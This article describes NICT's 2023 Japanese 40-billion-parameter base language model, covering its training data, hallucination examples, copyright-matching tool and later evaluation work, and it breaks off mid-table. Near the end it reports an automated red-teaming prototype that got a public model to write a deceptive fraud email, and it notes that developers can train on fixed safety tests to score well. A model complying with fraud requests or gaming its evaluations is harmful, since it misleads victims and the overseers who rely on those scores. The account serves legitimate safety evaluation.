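# NICT's 40-billion-parameter Japanese language model of 2023

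## Why NICT built a generative language model

On 4 July 2023 Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, announced in a press release that it had built a large language model for Japanese with about 40 billion parameters (NICT, 2023). Minister Matsumoto presented the model the same day at a University of Tokyo symposium on generative AI. NICT described the model as a prototype. Its researchers had finished it in May, using computers they already had and 350 GB of Japanese text they had collected from the web. Their priority was to complete one training run.

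A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on text to predict which words come next. It reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and it produces a passage by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and their count is a rough measure of its size. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token throughout a huge collection of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The training data is cheap because nobody has to label it, since the next word in the text is the right answer.

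Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Some then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. OpenAI used both to turn its GPT-3.5 model into ChatGPT. NICT had done neither by July 2023, so it had a base model, which continues whatever text a user types and has not been trained to follow instructions.

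### NICT's language systems before ChatGPT

NICT is Japan's only public research institute specialising in information and communications technology, according to Yutaka Kidawara, one of its executives. Kidawara (木俵, 2025), in *生成AI時代の情報通信技術* ("Information and communications technology in the age of generative AI"), dates its founding to April 2004 and counts 562 permanent staff twenty years later. Much of their work is outside AI, including keeping Japan's standard time, forecasting space weather and calibrating radio equipment. The language research happens mostly in the Keihanna district of Kyoto Prefecture. NICT's translation researchers made VoiceTra, a free phone app that covers 31 languages. The Data-driven Intelligent System Research Center, which built the 2023 model, had instead worked on extracting useful knowledge from the web.

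That work began with collecting web pages. Kiyonori Ohtake, who heads the centre, put the archive at about 40 billion Japanese pages after more than ten years of gathering. His paper *Data-driven Intelligent Communication Technologies at NICT* (Ohtake, 2022) also describes teams of annotators, led by linguists, who wrote training examples by hand. The best-known product is WISDOM X, a question-answering system that NICT opened to the public on a trial basis in 2015. A user types a question, the system searches for short passages that might hold an answer, and a neural network judges which of them do. It handles "why", "how" and "what happens if" questions as well as factual ones. The deep-learning version, released in March 2021, drew its answers from 6 billion pages, according to NICT's press release *大規模 Web 情報分析システム WISDOM X「深層学習版」の試験公開を開始* (2021). Its neural network was BERT, a type of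 language model that Google had introduced in 2018.

WISDOM X also supplies the small talk in MICSUS, a spoken dialogue system for older people who receive care at home. Care managers in Japan interview these people at least once a month about their health and habits, and MICSUS conducts part of the interview. NICT developed it with KDDI, NEC Solution Innovators and the Japan Research Institute. NICT later summarised a trial with 179 older people and 927 conversations in a call for research proposals (NICT's *フレイル予防のための音声対話システムの研究開発*). About 93% of the system's replies were appropriate, and it correctly interpreted about the same share of answers to health questions.

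According to Ryu Iida, a researcher at the centre, if someone wonders aloud whether care homes use robots, the chat software turns the remark into a question ("What happens if care homes use robots?"), sends it to WISDOM X and trims the answer into a spoken reply, for instance that staff turnover falls as care robots spread. The trimming is already a kind of text generation, and Iida (2022) reports in *Large-scale Natural Language Processing using Deep Learning Techniques at DIRECT* that the centre adapted BERT for it in 2020 and again in 2021. But the task was narrow, because a summary of a "why" answer could be at most 25 characters long and its content words had to come from the web passage.

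Meanwhile the centre was making its BERT models bigger. The one used in WISDOM X and MICSUS dated from early 2020 and had about 400 million parameters. In 2021 NICT was training one with about 5 billion, and by the end of 2022 it had moved on to one with 20 billion, half the size of the later generative model. Iida found that even when only partly trained, the 20-billion model was better than the 400-million one at recognising cause and effect in text. By 2023 NICT therefore had experience with large networks, but much less with letting them generate text freely.

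### Yes-or-no answers and free text

NICT calls BERT a discriminative model, which outputs one of a few fixed labels, and GPT a generative model, which writes text of any length. The July 2023 release illustrates the difference with an example about the height of Mount Fuji.

Given the question "How high is Mount Fuji?" and the candidate answer "2,000 metres", a discriminative model outputs NO. If the candidate is "3,776 metres", it outputs YES. The model only classifies answers as right or wrong, but this is enough for a question-answering system if another component supplies the candidates. In WISDOM X, they come from web pages. A generative model would normally receive only the question and write the answer itself, and nothing in the procedure prevents it from writing a wrong height in a fluent sentence.

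NICT concluded that discriminative models carry less risk of false information and bias, because a model that can only choose among preset labels rarely produces output its developers did not expect. This argument seems right, though it applies more to the model than to the system around it. WISDOM X can still return a false statement if someone published one and BERT accepts it, but unlike generated text, the statement comes from a page that a person wrote and a user can look up. NICT also acknowledged that people could use discriminative models in risky ways.

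Developers can also train either type of model to do the other's work. A generative model can do BERT's job if they train it to reply "the candidate answer is wrong" or "the candidate answer is right". They can convert a discriminative model into a generative one with additional training, as the centre had done for its answer summaries. NICT cautioned that developers can find out whether a converted model performs well only by testing it.

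### Caution, and a change of course

Until ChatGPT appeared, NICT treated generative models as basic research and did not build them at scale. In the 2023 release, it cited false information, bias and various kinds of misuse as the reasons. It had expected these problems to take time to solve and practical use to come somewhat later.

Ohtake had made the case in more detail in December 2022, and put cost first. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 514 times as many as the larger version of Google's BERT. A model of that size needs a great deal of computing power for every request as well as for training, and Ohtake doubted that anyone could offer a service good enough to justify the cost. The other difficulty was that a model able to perform many tasks without task-specific training is, for the same reason, hard for its developers to control. Nobody could guarantee that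 a dialogue system built on one would never insult a user. If it did, tracing the cause to a particular passage in the training text would be close to impossible, so whoever ran the service would be blamed. Kentaro Torisawa, a NICT fellow, later added the law on personal information to these concerns (Torisawa (鳥澤, 2025), in *NICTにおける国産LLM開発の取り組み*, "NICT's work on domestic LLMs").

NICT therefore planned to use models of moderate size, fine-tune them on its own hand-made data, and run them at a reasonable cost. Ohtake expected the giant models to do little more than show their potential for the time being. OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before the article appeared, and by Kidawara's account 100 million people had used it within two months. The forecast about practical use was plainly wrong, though the worries about control and liability have held up better.

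Ohtake also acknowledged in the same article that a "game changer" might suddenly make very large models practical. NICT had prepared for one by writing RaNNC, a program that automatically splits a neural network too big for one processor across many and trains the parts together. One of RaNNC's first uses was to train the 5-billion-parameter BERT.

NICT changed its policy after ChatGPT came out and began full-scale development in March 2023, according to Ohtake (大竹, 2024), in *NICTにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発* ("Research and development of large language models at NICT"). Other Japanese researchers were reacting too. Japan's language-processing society held an emergency panel that month, recalls Sadao Kurohashi, director of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), another public body (Kurohashi (黒橋, 2025), in *LLM-jp*). By May, NII was setting up LLM-jp, a group of researchers from institutes and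 companies, according to its *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established* (2024).

In July 2023, NICT reasoned that ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to how useful generative models were, that people were warning of effects on other fields, and that Japan urgently needed to strengthen its ability to develop such models. This implied that not building them had also become a risk, though NICT did not argue that anyone had solved the problems behind its earlier caution. The argument supports learning how to build the models more strongly than releasing one to the public, and a prototype without fine-tuning is reasonably consistent with it.

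### What NICT wanted from the model in July 2023

In its release, NICT presented the model largely as practice. It said that the work had taught it how to clean and filter text for pre-training and how to run pre-training on a large computing system, and it had already shared what it learned about training with research groups in Japan. It planned joint research with companies, universities and other national institutes. According to a summary slide accompanying the release, better accuracy would require repeated training runs, which would need computing resources on a certain scale.

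NICT also planned to use the model to improve its own systems, WISDOM X and MICSUS. It intended to fine-tune the model on data that its annotators had written over the years, including more than 1.5 million question-answering examples from WISDOM X. It was working on ways to detect invented or infringing passages in a model's output and remove them without losing the model's creativity.

NICT's most unusual aim was to generate hypotheses. It wanted software that writes specific, "sharp" scenarios of the future that nobody has thought of yet, as material for brainstorming between people and a dialogue system. Ohtake had already named a brainstorming system as the goal for about 2030 in 2022, before the change of policy. WISDOM X can only find what someone has already written, so this aim also explains why a group so worried about false output wanted a generative model.

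An example in Ohtake's 2024 slides illustrates what NICT wanted. In June 2023, its researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, how dialogue systems might improve older people's lives. The MICSUS team had already considered all of ChatGPT's suggestions during about five years of development. NICT's own scenario generator, then still in development, proposed ideas including a system that protects older people from fraudulent investment offers and one that organises barbecues with the neighbours. Ohtake concedes that the generator also produces poor scenarios. One hand-picked comparison doesn't show that the generator is more creative than GPT-4, and an idea can be new to the MICSUS team without being very original.

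### Later arguments, and the case for adapting foreign models

By 2024 NICT's staff were giving further reasons for a Japanese model that are not in the July 2023 release. Ohtake says foreign developers train their models mainly on English, with very little Japanese. If people in Japan come to rely on these models, Ohtake argues, Japanese positions, culture and identity could disappear from view, and the fees would go abroad. Ohtake calls this digital "serfdom" rather than tenancy, because a tenant farmer at least keeps an identity. Torisawa has the same worry about tourism and the content industry, and asks whether anyone will be able to tell Japanese anime from Disney's in a few generations. Kidawara adds national security, arguing that Japan needs domestic models even if they never make much money, because LLMs will become a main weapon in campaigns to manipulate opinion. *Research and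 development of large language models* (Ohtake, 2025), a journal article, gives the loss of "Japan's cultural uniqueness" in its English abstract as the leading reason for building models in Japan.

The premise about training data is sound, since a model trained on little Japanese text will probably be less accurate about Japan and write worse Japanese. The claim that Japanese culture could vanish as a result is much less well supported. The talks present it as a possibility and give no evidence that it has begun. These arguments also shouldn't be taken as the reasons for the March 2023 decision. People may have been discussing them by then, but the reasons NICT published at the time were about research capability.

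Ohtake raises an obvious objection, which is that a team could take a capable model that a foreign company gives away for free and train it further on Japanese text. The foreign developer has already paid for the most expensive stage, and a small team can do the rest. Developers in Japan have done this. In its report on Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data was about 60 percent Japanese, the news site The Decoder contrasts it with models that started from existing English ones and received more training on Japanese.

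Ohtake replies first that Japan would depend on foreigners for a core technology. The slides cite two precedents: the American software company VMware abruptly stopped selling its products through computer makers, and a failure hit Windows machines around the world. Ohtake also replies that if Japan does not build up its own technology and know-how now, it will never be able to develop domestic AI.

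The precedents are not very close. VMware's customers needed their supplier to keep selling, whereas a laboratory can keep running a model it has downloaded whatever the developer does next. The danger is that the developer may decide not to give away later models. A country that can only adapt models would then be stuck with an ageing one.

The argument about know-how is stronger, though "for good" overstates it. Fine-tuning someone else's model teaches little about assembling pre-training data or keeping a very large training run on course, the skills NICT said it had gained from the prototype. The cultural argument is less conclusive. Torisawa calls the quality and quantity of NICT's Japanese data one of Japan's few ways to win against competitors with more computing power, but a developer could train a foreign model on the same data. To show that this approach is inadequate, someone would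 have to train both kinds of model on the same Japanese text and compare them.

Kurohashi and Ohtake both support building LLMs in Japan but disagree about how open they should be. Kurohashi wants LLMs to be completely open. Ohtake wants to keep Japanese data and models from leaking abroad, and questions whether developers should release them as open source.

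## How the model was trained

### From 40 billion web pages to 350 GB of text

NICT trained the model on 350 GB of text, which it produced by filtering and processing its existing archive of about 40 billion Japanese web pages. That averages about nine bytes, or three Japanese characters, per archived page, so NICT presumably kept whole passages from a minority of the pages and nothing from the rest.

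Any filter would have to discard most of the archive. In 2024 NICT estimated that only about 2% of the text on Japanese web pages is proper sentences other than advertising. Advertising takes up roughly five times as much. The 350 GB was also small because NICT had originally selected it for a different purpose.

In its July 2023 release, NICT described the 350 GB as high-quality text with little noise, which it had been using to train its discriminative models. In 2022, Iida had explained how the centre made a set of that size for the BERT model it finished in early 2020. A program searched web text for statements of cause and effect, such as "global warming raises sea temperatures", and the centre kept only the passages that contained one. The result was about 100 times the size of Japanese Wikipedia. NICT also said in 2021 that WISDOM X's BERT was trained on about 350 GB of text. NICT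 did not say in 2023 that this was the same set, but the size and the earlier use match.

The choice suited WISDOM X's "why" and "what happens if" questions. Iida reports that in preliminary tests a BERT trained on these passages beat both one trained on Wikipedia and one trained on an equally large random sample of web text. The gains came in recognising cause and effect and in judging answers to factual questions. Both are discriminative tasks, so the results don't show whether the same passages suit a model that has to write recipes and film plots. A filter of this kind probably discards a lot of good stories, dialogue and description, but the set's great advantage in 2023 was that it was ready to use.

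### Predicting the next word

Text collected to train BERT can also be used to train a generative model, since neither needs labeled text. For BERT, a program hides some words at random and the network predicts them from the words on either side, while a generative model predicts each word using only the words before it.

Kurohashi (黒橋, 2024) illustrated next-word prediction at a symposium with five short texts about an apple. Japanese puts the verb last, so each text begins with the equivalent of "I" and "apple", and the verb is the word to predict. It is "ate" in three texts, "bit" in one and "punched" in one, so counting gives "ate" a probability of 0.6 and the other two verbs 0.2 each.

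Counting stops working for longer passages, since most of them have never appeared before. A large language model uses a neural network to estimate the probabilities instead. For each token in the training text, the program calculates a penalty:

penalty = −log (probability the network gave to the token that actually came next)

If the next word is "ate" and the network gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51, using natural logarithms. The penalty would be 1.61 at a probability of only 0.2. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce this penalty.

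### The training run

The model had 39.7 billion parameters. NICT trained it on 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. The run took 650.3 hours, or about 27 days, for a total of roughly 83,000 GPU-hours.

The model was too large to train in the memory of a single GPU. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up 79.4 GB, nearly all of an A100's memory. Training also stores several more numbers for each parameter to calculate how to adjust it. NICT therefore had to split the network across many GPUs. It had written software called RaNNC for this purpose, but did not say in the release whether it used it for this model.

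Each running copy of the finished model needed eight A100s, which are expensive processors, and replied within a few seconds. The model was less than a quarter the size of GPT-3, so this hardware requirement lends some support to Ohtake's concern in December 2022 about the cost of serving very large models.

NICT finished the model in May 2023, about two months after full-scale development began. The whole project, including the user interface, took around four months. NICT attributed the speed to its experience with earlier models and to the text it already had. The second reason is plausible, because when NICT later prepared new training text, labeling the examples for the filter alone took several months.

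### What NICT left out

NICT trained the model on short passages because its priority was to finish the run. Long passages need more memory and computation, since this type of network relates each token to all the tokens before it. As a result, the model could handle only short inputs and outputs. NICT did not publish the length of the passages. It had trained its earlier BERT models on sequences of at most 128 tokens for the first million steps, then on sequences of up to 512 tokens for another 100,000 steps so that they could handle longer inputs. It may have intended a similar second stage for the generative model, but it did not announce one.

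The model's Japanese was unpolished partly because NICT did not use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Still, skipping these stages was sensible, because a developer can add both later without repeating pre-training, which takes the most computing power.

Fine-tuning can take quite little data. Kurohashi says ChatGPT used 77,000 examples for fine-tuning and 300 billion words for pre-training. NICT had plenty of data in its 1.5 million WISDOM X examples, but it's less clear that it was the right kind. Annotators typically make such data by labelling candidate answers as right or wrong, as Ohtake described in 2022, which teaches a model to judge answers. Developers normally need examples of full and polite replies to teach a model to write them, so NICT would probably have had to rewrite some of its data.

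Reinforcement learning would also have needed judgements about which of several outputs people prefer. Developers of Japanese models have since put much more into both stages. For its LLM-jp-4 models of 2026, NII built fine-tuning data from about 1.3 million instructions and also used about 150,000 examples of preferred replies.

### Was 350 GB enough?

NICT said in the release that it did not consider the pre-training text sufficient and would collect more, mainly in Japanese. It did not publish the number of tokens, but this can be estimated from its later figures.

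In 2024 NICT counted 3.8 trillion tokens in a 22.9 TB collection of Japanese text, using its own tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). That is about six bytes, or two Japanese characters, per token. If the same rate holds for the 2023 text:

350 billion bytes ÷ 6 bytes per token ≈ 58 billion tokens

58 billion tokens ÷ 39.7 billion parameters ≈ 1.5 tokens per parameter

This is only an estimate, because NICT may have used a different tokenizer in 2023, which could change the count substantially. NICT estimates that OpenAI's tiktoken would split the same 22.9 TB into about 8 trillion tokens. At that rate, the 350 GB would contain about 122 billion tokens, or three per parameter.

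The best-known guideline in 2023 for balancing model size and training text came from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same amount of computing but had four times as many parameters and much less training text.

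By that rule, NICT's model needed about 790 billion tokens, nearly 14 times what it had. Its 58 billion tokens would have suited a model with about 3 billion parameters.

NICT did not publish how many passes it made over the training text, but its hardware limits the possible number. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and an A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At that maximum, NICT's 128 GPUs could have processed about 390 billion tokens in 650.3 hours, or ten per parameter. Real training runs often reach a third to a half of the maximum, which would mean two or three passes over 58 billion tokens. The model therefore almost certainly fell well short of 20 tokens per parameter, even counting repeated text, which is usually less useful than new text.

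NICT's ratio of training text to parameters is less unusual compared with models that came before the DeepMind paper. Kurohashi's figures for the model behind ChatGPT, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion words, give 1.7 words per parameter. (OpenAI has not confirmed the size of that model, but the figures match GPT-3.) Developers have since used far more text per parameter. According to NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* (2024), NII trained its Japanese model of that size on 2.1 trillion tokens, or 12 per parameter. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026) announced a model with 8.6 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,400 per parameter.

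The newer model is consistent with the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, who asked how to get the best model for a given training budget. A developer who expects many users also has to pay for every reply, and a small model is cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train one for far longer than the rule suggests. Twenty tokens per parameter is no longer a sensible target, but NICT's model had too little text for its size even by the standard of 2022. Accepting that shortfall was reasonable as a way to practise training a large network, though a smaller model would probably have been a better use of the computing.

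### The filter NICT built afterwards

The government gave NICT money from a supplementary budget to fix the shortage of training text. In December 2023 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set out how NICT would use the money to collect more text and make the text available to Japanese developers.

NICT then switched to choosing text with a BERT model. Several dozen workers went through 15,000 web pages containing 2.75 million sentences and marked what was worth keeping for training an LLM, and NICT trained the BERT model on these labels. According to NICT's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発* (2025) ("Building a training environment for LLM pre-training and developing small models to test it"), it applied the model to about 38.1 billion pages and removed duplicates, which produced the 22.9 TB collection.

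NICT contrasts this approach with the usual one, in which programmers write the filtering rules. Learning from examples seems a good choice here, because it is easier to recognise a useful sentence than to write a rule that picks out all of them. NICT now uses a discriminative model, the type it had long trusted, to select training text for its generative models.

The new collection is about 65 times the size of the old one, though both came from roughly the same number of pages. If the 2023 text was indeed the cause-and-effect set, NICT already had plenty of Japanese text in its archive but had not yet sorted it for model training. The new collection could have supplied a model the size of the 2023 prototype with about 96 tokens per parameter without repeating any text.

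Ohtake cautioned in 2024 that the only real test of the collection was to train models on it. NICT has since trained many trial models on parts of it and found that the quality and amount of data and the training settings often changed performance a great deal, in ways it had not expected. In early 2025, NICT trained two small models on a 2.7 TB sample, with passages of up to 8,192 tokens, to prepare for a larger run.

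The labels were about usefulness, so the filter does not by itself make the text safe. In 2024 NICT still planned to add checks for harmful content, personal information, text in other languages and nonsensical strings of words. Ohtake did not want to delete everything offensive or private, because a model trained without such text cannot recognise it. This is a fair point, but it leaves developers with the harder job of controlling how the model uses this text.

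Torisawa says NICT has offered the collection and its trial models to Japanese companies. In the financial year that began in April 2025, NICT added a 44.3 TB set built from 70 billion pages, according to its *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* ("Building an LLM faithful to Japanese culture and identity with one of the world's largest sets of high-quality Japanese data").

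## What the prototype could do, and its problems with hallucination, bias and misuse

### What NICT demonstrated

NICT judged that people could exchange text with the prototype in Japanese, though not at the level of ChatGPT. A user typed text into a chat-style window and the model continued it. NICT explained seven examples in a supplement to its July 2023 release.

One prompt was a rough phrase about a honeymoon in the Aegean, and the model continued it with a description of a cruise. The researchers chose the subject because someone connected with the team had honeymooned there, and that person had also enjoyed a cruise. The match is not very impressive, because cruises are a common way to see the Aegean and a model that picks likely words will often mention one. NICT noted that the phrase works as a question even though it is not proper Japanese, and expected fine-tuning to let users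 ask for a honeymoon plan in a full sentence.

Another prompt was about using AI to speed up scientific research. The model wrote that an AI would need to gather its own training data, and that this might avoid wasting resources. It also produced a recipe as a bulleted list and summarised a fairly long passage. NICT's staff had written the passage in the style of a blog post, so it could not have been in the training data, which makes the summary one of the more informative examples. Two other prompts called for lists of three and four items, and the model gave the right number each time. The last example was a synopsis of a film that does not exist.

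NICT also reported that the model could translate and write abstracts for research papers, but none of the seven examples NICT explained is a translation.

NICT chose these examples, so they show what the model could do on a good attempt, not how often it succeeded. Measuring that would require a test with questions fixed in advance and every answer scored. The success rate matters because NICT acknowledged that the model's output was short and unpolished, often rambled, and was sometimes false or meaningless. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications later reported that NICT had evaluated several of its language models, including much larger ones, and found that they could answer questions, write creatively and debate with "a certain accuracy". This finding is too vague to show how good the 2023 prototype was.

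### Searching the training text for copies

NICT also used the recipe to demonstrate a tool it was developing to make copyright checks easier. A language model can reproduce passages from its training text, and a user who publishes the output may infringe someone's copyright without knowing it. The tool automatically searched the training text for sentences similar to the ones the model had written, and put a red dotted line under any generated sentence that had a match. The user could click on the sentence to see the search result and the address of the web page the text came from.

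In the published example, the tool displayed only the main keywords of the matching text, because NICT feared that showing the text itself might infringe copyright. Users therefore have to open the original page to compare the wording, which they can't do if the page has disappeared.

A matching sentence does not prove infringement, because two cooks can independently write the same stock sentence about chopping onions or simmering for ten minutes. A model can also closely follow a story's plot in different words, which a search for similar sentences could easily miss. NICT published no figures on how many copied passages the tool caught or how many harmless passages it flagged.

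Still, it makes sense to search the training text, since a model can only have memorised what its developer trained it on. NICT could build the tool because it held all 350 GB of that text and had recorded where each part came from. Users of a foreign model could not run the same search if its developer kept the training data secret.

### The film about Motoori Norinaga

NICT's best-known example of an error by the model is a hallucination, meaning output that reads plausibly but is false or invented. The model wrote a synopsis of a film about Motoori Norinaga, an eighteenth-century scholar from the city of Matsusaka, and described how a "Matsusaka City Film Screening Committee" was promoting it. NICT looked for both and concluded that neither the film nor the committee existed.

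A base model produces such text by doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. It assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

This product does not depend on whether the film exists, and each step towards the invented committee was probably a reasonable guess. Web pages about Norinaga often mention Matsusaka. Japanese towns have committees that organise film screenings, and they usually have names like this one.

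The model could in principle have written that there is no such film, but people rarely write web pages saying that a film does not exist, so the pre-training data contains few examples of that reply. Fine-tuning can supply them, but the underlying problem remains because the model still generates text by predicting tokens.

NICT's later models also hallucinated. In March 2025 Torisawa showed one meant to predict criticism of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It generated the claim that the ministry offered translation technology to companies but did not use it itself. Torisawa had to add a note that the ministry does use NICT's translation engine. The model also generated a proposal for how the ministry might respond, and he added a note that nobody was considering it.

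### Is invention a kind of creativity?

NICT suggested that the film synopsis could also count as "a kind of creativity", and on its summary slide it called hallucination the other side of creativity. In 2024 it defended this idea, joking that a model that never hallucinated would be no help in drafting an original medium- to long-term plan for NICT. It argued that readers need to be able to see which parts of a text the model invented and judge whether invention suits the purpose.

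This condition is sensible, and the 2023 prototype did not meet it. A screenwriter could use the Norinaga synopsis for ideas, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what is showing in Matsusaka. It also mixes a real scholar and a real city with an invented film, which makes the invention more believable. The interface marked sentences that resembled the training text but did not mark inventions. NICT's researchers had to search Google for the committee, and when they found nothing, they labelled it on the slide "Created a fictitious organisation?"

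Invention and creativity are also probably less closely related than NICT implied. A wrong height for Mount Fuji is invented but not creative. In May 2026 NICT itself argued that a language model working alone produces probable text, which roughly means commonplace text, and is poor at combining ideas in unusual ways. The synopsis fits this later view quite well, since the film it describes is new only in that nobody has made it.

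### Bias and misuse

Bias in a language model is a systematic slant in its output, such as describing people of one nationality as criminals more often than people of other nationalities. Bias was one reason NICT was cautious before ChatGPT, but NICT reported no measurement of it in the prototype, either in the release or in its talks of 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the model may have been badly biased or only mildly so.

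A basic test for bias would not have been difficult. Researchers can give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, collect many continuations of each and count the hostile ones. There is some reason to expect bias, because NICT selected the training text for low noise, which does not remove prejudice from well-written sentences. If this was the text NICT had earlier selected for statements of cause and effect, it could easily include confident explanations of why some group behaves badly.

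NICT warned that deleting all harmful text from the training data would leave the model unable to recognise it. Even a model that should never write such language may need to recognise it. A model that summarises complaints about harassment, for example, has to understand the insults in them. However, a developer could use separate models to write and check text, training the checker on the worst material and leaving most of it out of the writer's training data. NICT was well placed to try this because it had long experience with models that only output labels.

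NICT also reported in July 2023 that some of the prototype's outputs suggested that people could misuse it.

By 2024 NICT expected "stray" generative AIs, whose developers and operators nobody can identify, to produce more false information than people could answer. It concluded that only other generative AIs could keep up. Ohtake proposes that several "justice-oriented AIs" debate each other and that humans make the final decision. NICT did not want software to delete suspect posts automatically, because no one can identify false news with complete accuracy and deletion could become careless censorship.

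NICT demonstrated one step towards this by having a model respond to the claim that Japan's health ministry was using coronavirus vaccines to reduce the population. NICT admitted that the model, which had only been through pre-training, was not yet good enough. Models trained on much the same web text may also share the same mistakes, so a debate between them might not expose the errors. NICT's call for diverse models partly addresses this. NICT also conceded that a justice-oriented AI might not behave as its developers intended.

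### Checking claims against the web

NICT's main remedy for hallucination was to search the web for evidence with WISDOM X, its older question-answering system. NICT runs this check on WISDOM-LLM, a software platform that lets developers connect several language models with WISDOM X and other programs. Torisawa presents the platform as a way to address three weaknesses of current models: they are unreliable, have few original ideas and tend to repeat whatever dominates their training data. He quotes a Japanese proverb that three people together have the wisdom of Monju, the Buddhist figure of wisdom.

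In an example of the procedure from NICT's 2024 slides, the question was why people drink coffee after meals. The platform gave several NICT models the opening words of an answer, "The reason people drink coffee after a meal is that". One of the models had 40 billion parameters and was probably the 2023 prototype or a closely related model. It wrote that caffeine stimulates gastric juices, which helps digestion, and that coffee contains chlorogenic acid, which helps to burn fat.

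The platform then turned statements from the answer into questions for WISDOM X. One question was, in effect, what follows from coffee containing chlorogenic acid. WISDOM X found a claim in a dieting blog post that chlorogenic acid helps burn fat, much as caffeine does. Finally, the platform scored the passage's support for the model's text at 0.991. NICT stressed that the system looks for reasons why a statement would be true, which goes further than searching for similar wording.

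The same screen shows a clear failure. A 13-billion-parameter model had written that chlorogenic acid prevents the skin from ageing. When asked why, WISDOM X returned a sentence describing chlorogenic acid as a type of polyphenol. That is not evidence about skin, yet it scored 0.993, higher than the passage about burning fat. All seven results on the screen scored at least 0.988. The scores are therefore of little use in deciding whether to believe a claim, and NICT did not publish a test of how often the procedure is right.

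Another weakness is that the web pages can be wrong, just as the model can. Several of the passages about coffee came from blogs about coffee or dieting. NICT acknowledged this problem and hoped eventually to rate the reliability of the pages as well.

NICT also tried the check on a text about Norinaga, and WISDOM X found web passages about two well-documented facts, his birth into a rich merchant family in Matsusaka and his absorption in the *Kojiki*. The invented committee is a much harder case, because a search for it finds nothing, as does a search for a real committee with no website. The system can warn that a statement has no support, but it can't conclude from this that the statement is false.

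For some tasks, NICT avoided the problem of hallucination by not showing users the model's text. Torisawa described a system that helps officials draft replies to questions in parliament and other assemblies. The language model only writes search questions, and the system responds with excerpts from government documents. If the model invents something, the result is a useless search rather than a false statement in an official reply. This is probably the most convincing of NICT's remedies, though it gives up the free-form writing that distinguishes a generative model.

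### The evaluation platform announced in 2026

In February 2026, NICT still listed hallucination as a risk, along with inappropriate expressions and possible copyright infringement, when it announced joint research with SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models (NICT, 2026). The partners planned to develop safety metrics and "guardrails" that block unsuitable user input and model output.

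A larger project is intended to test other developers' models too. On 14 October 2026 NICT, the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet announced that they would bring NICT's "active evaluation platform" into practical use, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) ("A platform that keeps checking generative AI with 'borderline questions'"). The plan builds on an agreement the three organisations signed in September 2025.

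The three organisations point out that most existing safety tests use a fixed set of questions. A developer can train a model on those questions, and it will then score well without being safer. NICT's platform generates new risky prompts automatically, sends them to the model under test and judges the replies. It also produces training data to correct the faults it finds.

Two parts of the platform exist as prototypes, both built on WISDOM X:

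- WISDOM-AR looks for replies that are discriminatory or offensive, or that encourage crime. In the published example it wrote a prompt requesting a deceptive email in the name of a fictitious authority. A publicly available model complied, and WISDOM-AR warned that the reply could lead to financial harm.
- WISDOM-CE looks for contradictions between a reply and a large number of web pages. A foreign model had retold the folk tale of Momotaro in a way that conflicted with the familiar plot, in which a dog joins the hero's journey to the island of ogres. WISDOM-CE found the conflict.

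Momotaro is an easy case because so many people have written the story down. The Norinaga film would be harder for WISDOM-CE because an invented committee might not contradict anything on the web.

Fresh prompts are a good response to developers who train on the test. The other option is secrecy, which the government-backed AI Safety Institute was considering for its own benchmark project. Japan AISI's *JAI-Trust* (2026) proposes hiding the questions, the criteria and the verdicts on individual replies from the people who submit a model. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the test. Changing the prompts makes scores hard to compare, because two models tested a month apart may face questions of unequal difficulty.

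NICT also plans to generate training data with the same platform, WISDOM-AR. A model trained on this data might learn to produce whatever the platform accepts, including its mistakes. Checking for this would require comparing the platform's assessments with those of people who did not help build it.

The three organisations have not published error rates for either prototype, so the evidence that the prototypes work consists of individual examples. 日本時事新聞 reports that the organisations say the platform is becoming able to detect hate speech, defamation, possible hallucinations and slanted output. Sakura Internet intends to try it on the Japanese and foreign models it hosts and check whether the evaluations are valid. It hopes to begin operation in the financial year starting in April 2027.

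NICT was still at an early stage in March 2026, when it asked suppliers for information about the computers it would need, including at least 100 pebibytes of storage (about 113 million gigabytes) (NICT, 2026). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has since requested about 46 billion yen for the platform in the 2027 budget. The October announcement did not specify which models the platform will test, how often, or how much of the results the public will see.

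## Comparison with other models, press coverage and NICT's later models

### How the prototype compared with other models of 2023

NICT published no benchmark scores for its prototype, which it did not consider comparable with ChatGPT. Without scores, the best available comparison is of how developers built their models and who could use them. GPT-3 is older than the other models in the table, but Japanese developers were still comparing the size of their models with it.

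| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tuning | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT prototype (July 2023) | 39.7 billion | 350 GB, all Japanese | None | Apparently never published |
| NEC (July 2023) | 13 billion | Multilingual, amount not stated | None for the published scores | Sold to businesses |
| LLM-jp-13B (October 2023) | 13 billion | About 300 billion tokens, half Japanese | Base and tuned versions | Free to download |
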